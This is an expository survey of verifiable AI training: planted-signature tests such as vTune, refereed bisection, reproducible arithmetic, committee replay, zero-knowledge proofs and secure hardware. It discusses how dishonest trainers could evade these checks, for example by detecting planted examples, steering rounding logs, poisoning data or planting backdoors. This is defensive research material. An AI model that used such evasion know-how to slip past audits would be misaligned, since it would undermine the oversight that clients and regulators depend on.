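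*vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The customer copies about 0.5 percent of the dataset's examples, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and a signature phrase to the start of each copied answer, and shuffles the copies into the dataset. A language model writes both phrases to resemble the surrounding data. After fine-tuning, the customer sends the model about ten of the planted prompts and checks whether its answers contain the signature.

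A provider that returned the original model unchanged would almost certainly fail. For a provider that had never seen the signature, the chance of passing by guessing was between $10^{-33}$ and $10^{-46}$ on the seven datasets tested. Honest fine-tuning usually taught the model the signature. On six of the datasets, two open models produced it for at least 60 percent of the planted prompts. On the seventh, Japanese news summaries, the rates were 61 and 36 percent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, produced it every time. The planted examples did little or no harm to the models' ordinary performance. In a workshop version, Zhang, Potti and Goldblum (2024) put the typical cost at $1 to $3.

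These tiny probabilities apply to a provider that did nothing, but one that trained on part of the data is much harder to catch. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that with 50 planted examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of half, a provider would need to use about 51 percent of the data for an even chance of passing. In their experiments, though, the pass mark was 10 percent, or five planted examples. A provider that trained on a random tenth of the data would include at least five about 57 percent of the time, and one that trained on a fifth would do so about 98 percent of the time.

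Raising the pass mark wouldn't solve this, because every planted example carries the same trigger and signature. In one of the team's tests, five planted examples were enough for the model to produce the signature every time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000, while one or two had no effect. A provider that happened to include five of the 50 planted examples could therefore pass a test on all of them.

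The customer could use ten different pairs of phrases with five copies of each. A random fifth of the data would contain three or more copies of a given pair only about 6 percent of the time, so a provider that trained on only that fifth would probably fail on most pairs.

A provider could also look for the planted examples and train only on those. GPT-4o found them when they made up 10 of 100 examples but not at the recommended 0.5 percent. Searching for repeated phrases worked better. On two of five datasets, ranking ten-word phrases by frequency exposed the signature after the provider had gone through only 0.5 percent of the examples. The team considers the attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know how long the signature is, but a provider could try several lengths.

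Passing the test honestly shows only that the customer's data had some effect. The test can't show how many times the provider trained on the data, or whether it trained all the weights or only a small added set. It also can't reveal undeclared data, since a provider that mixed in its own examples would produce the signature just as reliably.

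## How is a disputed training run settled without rerunning all of it?

Random checks can miss undeclared data packed into a few steps, but repeating the whole run would expose it, since one altered batch changes every later set of weights. In optimistic verification, the trainer posts the finished model with commitments to its checkpoints, and the result stands unless a challenger who has repeated the run reports a different one. A referee then settles the dispute. This takes very little computing power, because the referee only has to find one operation that one of the two parties computed wrongly, rather than work out the correct final weights.

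Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of an education start-up that pays a provider to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion weights. If the model later behaves suspiciously, the start-up can ask a rival provider to repeat the run. If the rival gets different weights, the two providers can take the dispute to a judge who can repeat only a small part of the training.

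### Halving the dispute

Suppose a trainer slips an undeclared batch into step 50,000 of a 78,000-step run. The trainer and the challenger each hold a fingerprint of the training state after every step. They agree on the starting state but not the final one. The referee uses bisection, or repeated halving, and first asks both for their fingerprints at the halfway point, step 39,000. These match, so the referee sets the first half aside and asks for the fingerprints at the middle of the second half.

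| Round | Step compared | Fingerprints | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,000 | match | 39,000 to 78,000 |
| 2 | 58,500 | differ | 39,000 to 58,500 |
| 3 | 48,750 | match | 48,750 to 58,500 |
| 4 | 53,625 | differ | 48,750 to 53,625 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 17 | 50,000 | differ | 49,999 to 50,000 |

This 78,000-step run needs at most 17 rounds, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072. A run ten times as long would need only three more. Each party sends 17 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes in total. The referee then takes the agreed state after step 49,999, replays step 50,000 with the declared batch, and checks which party's result matches.

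A dishonest trainer gains nothing by lying during the search. A fingerprint that matches the challenger's moves the dispute to a later stretch, and one that differs moves it to an earlier stretch. Either way, the remaining stretch starts from a state that the parties agree on and ends at one that they don't. The last remaining step has one agreed input and two claimed outputs, so at least one output is wrong. Under Srivastava and colleagues' rules, a trainer who doesn't reveal a fingerprint in time fails the audit, and the judge can also penalise a challenger for a false alarm.

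The method comes from cryptography. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to two or more untrusted servers, a setup they called refereed delegation. Their *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a protocol that works for any efficiently computable function and whose number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the computation's length. They built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

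Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, brought the idea to Ethereum, a blockchain limited to small computations because each of its operators repeats every one. In their system, TrueBit, one participant does a large computation, and the network acts as referee only if somebody disputes the answer. Srivastava and colleagues adapted this dispute procedure, called a verification game, to model training.

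### From one step to one operation

A single training step can still be too much for the referee to rerun, because a large model's checkpoint takes many gigabytes and computing a step from it needs even more memory. *Verde* describes a procedure that narrows the dispute further, to one operation inside the step, such as a single matrix multiplication.

Verde also changes the search for the disputed step, because fingerprinting a large model after every step is slow. For a model with 8 billion weights, Verde reports that hashing the weights and the optimizer's running averages took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Doing that after each of 78,000 steps would take more than 13 days. Instead, each trainer saves a limited number of checkpoints, say 100, and sends all their fingerprints to the referee at once. For the 78,000-step run, this narrows the dispute to 780 steps. The trainers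 rerun those steps and save a checkpoint every 8 steps, then rerun the 8 steps that remain. This takes three exchanges instead of 17, and each trainer repeats about 1 percent of the run. However, storing 100 copies of the 8-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes.

For the disputed step, each trainer lists every operation in a fixed order. Each entry gives the operation, the sources of its inputs, and the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The fingerprint of a checkpoint is the Merkle root of the entries for the step that produced it, so a trainer can't substitute a new list when the dispute reaches that step. The referee finds the first entry on which the two lists differ. If the operations differ, the referee checks them against the model's specification. If an input differs, the referee looks it up in the agreed checkpoint or in an earlier entry that both parties accepted. The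 referee has to rerun the operation only if the inputs agree and the outputs differ. Even the largest operation in most language models can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

### What one honest party can and cannot guarantee

The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one of the trainers is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. But if every trainer is dishonest and they disagree, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining trainer's wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, no dispute begins. Two trainers could do this by colluding, or by renting machines from the same faulty data centre.

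The honest party must also repeat the run. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to expect unpaid volunteers to do this in a large public system, so TrueBit pays people to check results. A second trainer could still copy the first one's answer. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes that each participant mix a private secret into its saved states and publish a Merkle root of them, so that nobody can pass off a copied answer as independent work.

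The challenger needs the data, the settings, the random seeds and enough hardware for the whole run. If the trainer fine-tunes a secret model, the challenger must also be someone the trainer trusts with the weights. A client that hires two trainers from the start pays for at least twice the computation of ordinary training.

### Why honest machines disagree

Bisection works only if honest parties get identical fingerprints. On ordinary hardware, rounding differences usually prevent this. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help, because comparing two fingerprints doesn't show how close the underlying states are. An honest trainer and an honest challenger with different graphics processors would therefore disagree almost from the first step, and the referee would rule against whichever party's hardware differed from its own.

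Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example in a 16-bit format:

$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001$

The exact sum is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 processor gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0, though neither chip is faulty. The small terms are lost if a chip adds them while 65,504 is still in the sum.

Processors divide long sums differently, and Srivastava and colleagues also point to memory delays, which vary between processors and change the order in which partial results arrive. Training software's repeatable mode guarantees the same result only on the same type of processor.

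Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make honest machines agree exactly.

### Logging the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues have both the trainer and the challenger compute in 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits after every layer of the network. Differences between machines start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them before they can grow, but occasionally it makes them larger. Suppose the machines round to whole numbers. If the trainer computes 2.4999 and the challenger computes 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the challenger follows the log and rounds 2.5001 down to 2.

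The challenger shouldn't always round in the same direction as the trainer. If the trainer computes 2.9999 and rounds up to 3 while the challenger computes 3.0001, rounding up would take the challenger to 4, whereas ordinary rounding gives both of them 3. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its value is far enough from the nearest rounded number. Otherwise, it logs an instruction to ignore the entry and round normally.

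The researchers tested this on three types of Nvidia processor by training the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. The results were identical for every pairing of processors, but rounding without the log failed. With unoptimised code, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the challenger took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

After compression, the log took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 run lasted 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 64, or about 78,000 steps, so its log would come to roughly 7.5 terabytes. The challenger had to correct its rounding at only about 25 of some 456 million logged entries per step, but nobody can predict which entries those will be.

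A dishonest trainer might use the log to influence the result. If the trainer knows which processor the challenger uses, it can find the values that fall near a rounding boundary and choose the rounding directions that suit it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that there are too few such values to matter, but 25 per step over 78,000 steps is nearly two million choices. They argue more convincingly that a client who accepts any order of the training data should accept these variations too, because hardware differences changed the model much less than shuffling the data did. But the hardware differences they measured were accidental, and they leave deliberate steering to future work.

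The method also assumes that the machines' errors always stay within the extra digits. *Verde* objects that nothing guarantees this.

### Fixing the order of additions

RepOps, the Verde team's fixed-order library, needs no log. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum:

$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$

A processor can compute different entries at the same time and in any order without changing the result, but the additions within each entry have to follow a fixed order. RepOps therefore computes entries in parallel and does the additions for each one in sequence, which uses the processor less fully.

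The added computing time depends heavily on the model and the processor. Training a language model with about a billion weights took 67 percent longer than with standard software on an A100 and 374 percent longer on the older, smaller T4. For DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, training took 312 percent longer on the A100 and 258 percent longer on the T4. The slowdown is greatest for small matrices because they leave more of the processor idle. If a client hires two trainers who both use A100s, the billion-weight job takes about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. This version worked only on single processors and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large models train on many processors at once and mostly in shorter formats.

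Donaghy and colleagues extended the method to a cluster when they trained Open-1B. The run used 48 H100 processors for 27.8 days and about 400 billion tokens of text. It had 80,957 steps, so bisection would again take 17 rounds. Besides the arithmetic inside each processor, the order of the training text and the way gradients are combined across processors had to stay fixed. The text order depends only on the random seed and the list of data files, so it is the same for any number of processors. The cluster adds the processors' gradients together in a fixed pairing. Someone replaying a step on one machine computes each processor's gradients in turn and combines them in the same order. Graphics processors and ordinary processors can also round division differently, so the team replaced each division with multiplication by a number computed in advance.

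On the full cluster, the reproducible software ran 5.2 times slower than well-optimised standard software. The gap is much larger than the 67 percent in the Verde tests, probably because the standard software here used fast 16-bit arithmetic. Fingerprinting the state added about six seconds to every step, bringing the slowdown to 6.7 times. The team had already reduced the overhead by training most of the network with 8-bit numbers.

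The slowdown also limited the model's quality, because Donaghy and colleagues could train on only a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2.

Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify part of the run, starting from the published checkpoints, because a single H100 would need about 2.4 years to repeat all of it at the speed they measured. On an H100, the 100 steps between two checkpoints take about a day in the main phase of the run, and there are 810 such stretches. The volunteers would have to cover every stretch to rule out tampering with even one step. They would also rely on RepOps, a proprietary library, and a fault in it would affect both the original run and the replay.

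### Imitating the trainer's chip

Badash and colleagues took the opposite approach in Hawkeye. The trainer uses its normal software at full speed, and the verifier reproduces how the trainer's processor behaves on an ordinary processor. The verifier only needs to know which type of processor the trainer used.

Nvidia doesn't publish every detail of how its matrix units add numbers, so the researchers worked out the rest by testing specially chosen inputs. In one test, they gave some of the products huge values that cancel exactly and gave the others tiny values. If the chip adds the huge products as a separate group, they cancel before it adds the tiny ones, which are then preserved. The test showed that an A100 adds its running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to the result. An H100 adds all 16 products and the running total together, and it keeps 25 binary digits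 where the A100 keeps 24. Both chips cut off the excess digits instead of rounding.

A simulator built from these findings matched the real processors bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took it 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple laptop processor, while an H100 running at its peak rate would take about a seventh of a millisecond. The simulator is too slow to repeat a training run, but a referee who has to recompute only one disputed operation could easily use it. The challenger still has to repeat the whole run, and so would need the same type of processor as the trainer.

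Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, on three generations of Nvidia processors. The researchers have not yet built it into a complete model, and it needs further work to cover operations such as attention, which language models use to relate words to one another.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that gives identical outputs on ARM and x86 CPUs. The result applies to running a finished model, which is much simpler than training one.

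### Accepting small differences

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still accepts a result by default but drops exact agreement and bisection. The trainer saves its state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states. The protocol then draws some intervals at random, and each member of a small committee replays them on its own hardware. Using the same batch, each member computes the gradient at the replayed weights and at the trainer's recorded weights, then compares the two gradients number by number.

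The committee compares gradients because steps such as clipping, which caps the size of an update, can keep a deviation from showing in the weights. It sorts the differences by size and checks them at 23 points from the smallest to the largest, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few numbers. To set the limits on these differences, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and tripled the largest differences they saw. Before the tripling, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps.

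OVIG was tested against four shortcuts on four models: dropping part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the input. The committee's check caught every case, and the differences were typically 700 to 2.4 million times the limit. In a harder test, the attacker mixed in a gradient designed to change a chosen prediction, at the highest strength that would pass the check. This changed 86 percent of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model, when there was no check, and none under OVIG. A tolerance on the distance between weights, as in the original proof-of-learning scheme, let all the attacks on Qwen3-4B succeed when the saved states were 2,000 steps apart.

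Su and colleagues estimated the storage and added computation needed to check a million-step run that fine-tuned 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Saving the training state every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. With 5 percent of the intervals between saved states checked, they put the added computation at 14.3 percent. That figure looks low, because five committee members who each replay 5 percent of the steps would together repeat 25 percent of the run.

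OVIG's guarantee is weaker than that of refereed delegation. It requires a majority of the committee to be honest, and a trainer who tampers with only one of the 500 intervals escapes the 5 percent check 95 percent of the time. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer's running averages, which a trainer could use to steer the weights.

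## Can a cryptographic proof or secure hardware replace replay?

Replay requires the trainer to reveal its data and weights to a verifier with enough hardware to repeat at least a few training steps. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can prove that it trained the model as declared, and a verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the data or the model. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than the training. Secure hardware offers a similar assurance with much less computation, but the verifier must trust the company that made the chip.

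### What a proof of training states

The trainer first publishes two commitments, $C_M$ to the finished model $M$ and $C_D$ to the dataset $D$. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the claim as three equations:

$C_M = \text{Com}(M; r), \qquad C_D = \text{Com}(D; \rho), \qquad M = \text{Train}(D)$

Here Com is the commitment procedure, $r$ and $\rho$ are random strings that hide the contents, and Train is a public training algorithm with its settings. The verifier sees only the commitments and the algorithm. The proof convinces the verifier that the trainer knows values of $M$, $D$, $r$ and $\rho$ that satisfy all three equations, and reveals nothing else about the model or the data. An honest trainer always passes, and a trainer who knows no such values has a negligible chance of passing. For a neural network, the algorithm must also fix the starting weights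 and the order of the batches, or the trainer could choose them to its advantage.

The third equation has no tolerance, so the tiny invented steps that fooled Jia and colleagues' scheme would not satisfy it. If the proof covers every step, a false step also can't go unchecked.

### How a training step becomes a circuit

Most proof systems work on an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. The trainer runs the step, keeping and committing to every intermediate result. The proof shows that each result follows from its inputs by combining millions of small equations into a few polynomial equations, which the verifier tests at random points. A false equation almost never holds at a random point. Peng, Zhao and colleagues note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) that neural networks suit proof methods designed for layered computations.

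The circuit uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Training uses fractions, so most systems convert them to fixed-point numbers by multiplying by a fixed factor, such as 65,536, and rounding, so 0.75 becomes 49,152. Multiplying two such numbers applies the factor twice, so the circuit has to divide by 65,536 and drop the remainder. This rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the trainer supplies the quotient and the remainder. The circuit checks that they reproduce the product and that the remainder lies between 0 and 65,535, for example by splitting it into 16 binary digits and checking that each is 0 or 1.

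The ReLU function, which many networks apply after each layer, replaces negative numbers with zero. It causes the same difficulty because the circuit has to establish each number's sign. Sun and Zhang's *zkDL* (2023) provides special proofs for ReLU and for its counterpart in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Newer systems often have the trainer prove that an input and its output appear together in a lookup table of precomputed values.

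The backward pass makes the circuit much larger. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more, one for the gradient of the weights and one to pass the gradient to the previous layer. The optimizer then needs a square root and a division for every weight.

A trainer could also cheat by exploiting the proof's use of remainders. Suppose the prime is 101 and the circuit checks 1 ÷ 3 by multiplying the claimed answer by 3. An answer of 34 would pass, because 3 × 34 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. Melissaris and colleagues found security gaps in earlier proofs of training and warn that deliberate overflow of this kind threatens machine-learning proofs in general. Their protocol checks that each number stays within its allowed range.

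### Joining the steps into one proof

A separate proof for every step would leave the verifier with thousands to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that avoids this by using incrementally verifiable computation. Each proof after the first shows that its own step is correct and that the trainer holds a valid proof for the step before. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and the verifier checks only that one.

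A cryptographic proof spares the verifier from replaying the training, but the trainer still has to prove every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that the trainer's work in such systems grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### What the proofs cost

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built an early proof system for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Training on 262,144 examples with 1,024 inputs each, for one pass through the data, took 72 seconds including the proof, which was 350 megabytes. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the task using their method, which logs how numbers round. Training and auditing took 7 seconds, and the log was 106 kilobytes. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike their own method, the earlier system reveals nothing about the data and needs no trusted auditor.

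Proving the training of a deep network takes much longer. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a simplified VGG-11 image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

Recent systems for language models cover only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the added matrices. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step job would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it takes less than a fifth of a second. Using fixed-point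 numbers and lookup tables raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

For some models, the trainer does not have to prove the training steps. XGBoost, a method for data in tables, builds hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Repeating this inside a proof would be slow, because the trainer would have to sort the examples at every branch without revealing where they went. Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees instead. Their circuit runs every example through every tree, adds up the errors at each branch and checks that no other split would have been better. It can check the trees in parallel. On random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, their method was three to six times faster than the closest earlier system. The accuracy of their fixed-point version of XGBoost was within 1 percent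 of the standard version's.

Tan and colleagues also prove only that the finished model is close to the best possible fit to the data, without proving each training step. This suits models such as logistic regression, whose error has a single lowest point. It would show little about how a deep network was trained, and no comparable shortcut exists for such networks.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

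Graphics processors normally train in floating point, where the position of the decimal point varies from number to number. A fixed-point proof therefore describes a slightly different calculation, and it applies to a different set of weights unless the trainer also trains in fixed point.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a proof in which the trainer and the verifier both use rounded numbers. The verifier always accepts a result within a small distance $\Delta_0$ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects one further away than a larger distance $\Delta$. A cheating trainer could try to start with a badly wrong result and use the error allowance at each layer to shrink the error slightly until the result passes. The proof prevents this by setting the allowances backwards from the input, so that a large error at the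 end can't shrink enough to pass.

Their result is mathematical, and they have not applied it to training. The number of digits their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. A training step on a large network involves hundreds of operations in sequence, so ordinary 16-bit training would probably be too coarse. Even with enough digits, a cheat could make changes smaller than $\Delta$.

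### Can anyone prove a frontier training run?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the computation of a large training run by about 500,000. They argue that trainers could support such proofs with only 2 to 10 percent more computation. Most of the saving comes from sampling, since the trainer proves a small part of the run that an auditor selects at random. The scheme works as follows:

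1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the trainer's processors compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step. A device controlled by the auditor separately hashes the traffic between the machines.
3. After the auditor has signed the end of this record, it opens a secret number to which it committed before training. The number determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must prove.
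4. The trainer reruns the selected computation and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The virtual machine checks them against the published roots and recomputes only the selected entries.

The auditor's device is there because a trainer could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

The virtual machine checks floating-point operations directly, so it can't use a well-known shortcut for checking matrix products. In exact arithmetic, a verifier can check $C = AB$ by picking a random list of numbers $r$ and testing whether $A(Br) = Cr$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. In floating point, the two sides round differently, so an honest result would fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recompute 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product. If 1 percent of the entries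 are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about one in $10^{20}$. But if only one of the 33.5 million entries in one of their example products were wrong, the check would miss it 99.99 percent of the time. They leave open how small a harmful change could be.

Much of the scheme has not been implemented. The figures for the largest runs assume a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, and a training budget of $100 million.

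| Part of the scheme | Evidence so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | Measured on eight H100 processors with a 7-billion-weight model | 1.6 to 8.2% more training time |
| Hashing during training | Prototype measured at 1.6 to 3.3%; the lower figure is a target | 0.5 to 1.5% |
| Proof of one full training step | Estimate | 7 hours on 1,024 processors, about $14,000 |
| Backward pass proved in floating point | None, even for a million weights | Unknown |
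| Auditor's network device | No open design that is fast enough; no agreed way to match traffic to the arrays | Unknown |

The slowdown for repeatable arithmetic is much smaller than the fivefold one that Donaghy and colleagues measured, probably mainly because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need a run to repeat only on the same type of processor. Their measurement leaves out one common way of splitting a model, in which several processors in one machine share each layer. Repeatable settings cut the speed of communication between those processors by 64 to 89 percent, but the team expects custom software to recover most of that loss.

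The estimate for the proofs is also low because the auditor asks for so few. The suggested mix costs about $326,000 and includes only ten full-step proofs. If 1 percent of the steps were false, ten random full-step proofs would have a 90 percent chance of missing them all. The mix also has more than 10,000 cheaper proofs that each check one array or a few layers, but these help only if they check the part of a false step that is wrong. Elsewhere the team calculates a miss rate of about 4 in 100,000, but that assumes 1,000 sampled steps. By its figures, 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $7 million to $14 million, which could more than double the overhead.

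The scheme looks more practical for checking how much computation a trainer used. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra rules to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. A trainer could commit to a limit in advance, and each proof would include a running total that must stay below it. Extra training steps would appear as extra network traffic. If the trainer used ten times the declared data, nine out of ten batches would contain undeclared examples, so two random checks would catch the trainer 99 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

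The circuit may also need redesigning for real chips. It adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value, but Badash and colleagues found that an H100 adds 16 products at once and cuts off the extra digits. A circuit that doesn't match the chip would reject honest training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the need for a separate circuit for each type of processor among 13 open problems. Another is that chips make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and a verifier can't use the proof to tell such an error from tampering.

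They estimate that a working demonstration would take about three years. The riskiest part is the backward pass, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), both of which are now common in frontier training.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

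A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. The machine's owner can start a program there but can't read or alter it while it runs, if the protection holds. When the program loads, the processor hashes the code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier who knows the expected hash can tell which program produced a result. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of such hardware as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high.

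Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe AICert, a related approach built by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security. It uses Trusted Platform Modules, security chips that most servers already contain. The chip records hashes of the software that the machine loads and ties them to the training data, the code and the finished weights. The prototype covers only fine-tuning on public data with rented Microsoft machines, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could confirm that training introduced no backdoors, but they list detecting poisoned data as future work, and a hash identifies the data without showing whether they are safe.

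Running all training inside a trusted execution environment is rarely practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that training a modest image model this way took 31 times as long as usual, and large language models didn't fit in the protected memory. Its system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary graphics processors and uses the protected environment only to replay a sample of the training afterwards. This also lets a client check a model whose weights the provider keeps secret.

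AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. During training, the provider hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the hashes to the client. After training ends, the client picks blocks to check. A protected environment on the provider's side loads each one, checks the hashes, repeats the computation and reports only whether the results match. One block's output is the next block's input, so a cheating provider can't change one without causing a mismatch with the other.

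For language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, this recording slowed training by 11 to 36 percent, depending on block size, and used 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. The table gives the calculated detection rates for the smaller model, with blocks of four layers by eight steps.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
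| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, only blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Checking 5 percent of the blocks in this small job means replaying about seven of them. At 48 seconds each, that takes more than five minutes of protected computing, compared with 63 seconds for the original training. The checks can run in parallel and don't use graphics processors. As with other sampled replay, the overhead relative to training would be smaller for a longer job.

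The protected environment runs on an ordinary processor, which rounds differently from the graphics processor, so AFTUNE accepts small differences. In tests on weights, planting a backdoor required changes far larger than the rounding error. But when the researchers used AFTUNE to check a finished model's answers in a 16-bit format, harmful changes could be as small as the rounding error, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers.

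AFTUNE's guarantee fails if someone breaks the protected environment, and its designers leave such attacks out of their analysis. This gap is significant because the provider may have physical control of the machine. The client must also trust the manufacturer, which could sign a false statement or give its keys to a government. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this as a serious problem for agreements between states, since only a few companies make the chips. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. Their own scheme still depends on trusted hardware, although in its strongest form the auditor owns that device.

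### What a correct proof leaves open

Like replay, a valid proof shows only that the trainer applied the declared procedure to the committed data, which may include poisoned examples or leaked test questions. Zero knowledge makes such problems harder to notice, because the verifier can't inspect the data. A client that supplied the dataset can still compare the commitment with its own copy.

Trainers can prove further facts about hidden data. Melissaris and colleagues mention proving that a dataset excludes certain copyrighted material. Akgül and colleagues' proof enforces limits on how many examples come from each source. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags less than an agreed share of the examples. These proofs depend on information that the cryptography can't check. If a trainer labels an example with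 the wrong source, the proof will count it under that source. Harmful text that the classifier misses won't count toward the agreed share.

A proof about one run also gives no information about the trainer's other runs. A trainer could train a hundred models from different random seeds and provide a proof only for the one that scores best on a test the trainer has already seen. Cryptography can prove that the score is correct, but somebody still has to supply test examples that the trainer hasn't seen.

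## How do outside validators test claimed model quality?

Running a finished model on test examples takes far less computation than training it. The harder part is to keep the trainer from preparing for the examples, and to get an honest score from validators who may be strangers themselves. Most systems follow some version of this procedure:

1. The trainer commits to the finished weights or hands them over.
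2. Someone draws or reveals test examples that the trainer hasn't seen.
3. Validators run the model on the examples and score its answers.
4. The network combines the validators' scores into one.
5. The network accepts the claim if the combined score reaches the promised level. In a contest, the best score wins.

The weights have to come first because a trainer who has already seen the examples can train on them.

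### Who holds the test data

An early version of this procedure ran on Ethereum. *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) describes a contract, a program that the blockchain's operators run and that can hold and pay out money. A customer deposits a reward, and the contract pays whoever submits the best model for the customer's data. A customer who chose the test examples after the deadline could also cheat, by picking ones that no model can answer and keeping both the reward and the submitted weights.

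The contract keeps the customer from filling the test set with bad data by choosing the test groups at random after the customer has fixed the dataset. The customer splits the dataset into groups of five examples, adds a random number to each group and publishes the hashes. The contract then uses the hashes of recent blocks to pick 80 percent of the groups at random for training. The customer reveals those groups, and trainers submit their models. The customer then reveals the remaining groups, which the contract checks against the published hashes and uses for scoring.

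Some customers also help run the blockchain, and they might wait for a draw that suits them. The contract allows them only five blocks, or about a minute. With ten groups there are 45 possible splits, so five attempts give an 11 percent chance of getting one particular split. With 30 groups the chance is below one in 100,000. These figures assume that only one split suits the customer, and the chance is higher if several do.

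If the customer never reveals the test groups, the contract scores the models on the training data instead. It then pays the trainer whose model best fits examples everyone already had.

The main limitation was the expense of computing on Ethereum. The contract could run only small networks with whole-number arithmetic, and at January 2018 prices, storing the MNIST digits on the blockchain would have cost about $302,500. Scoring every entry at once could exceed the limit on computation per block, so each trainer asked the contract to score their own model. Trainers could first score all the public entries on their own computers, so only those likely to win needed to pay for this. GeekWire reported that the first contest produced a winner, whose model predicted how an area of the United States would vote.

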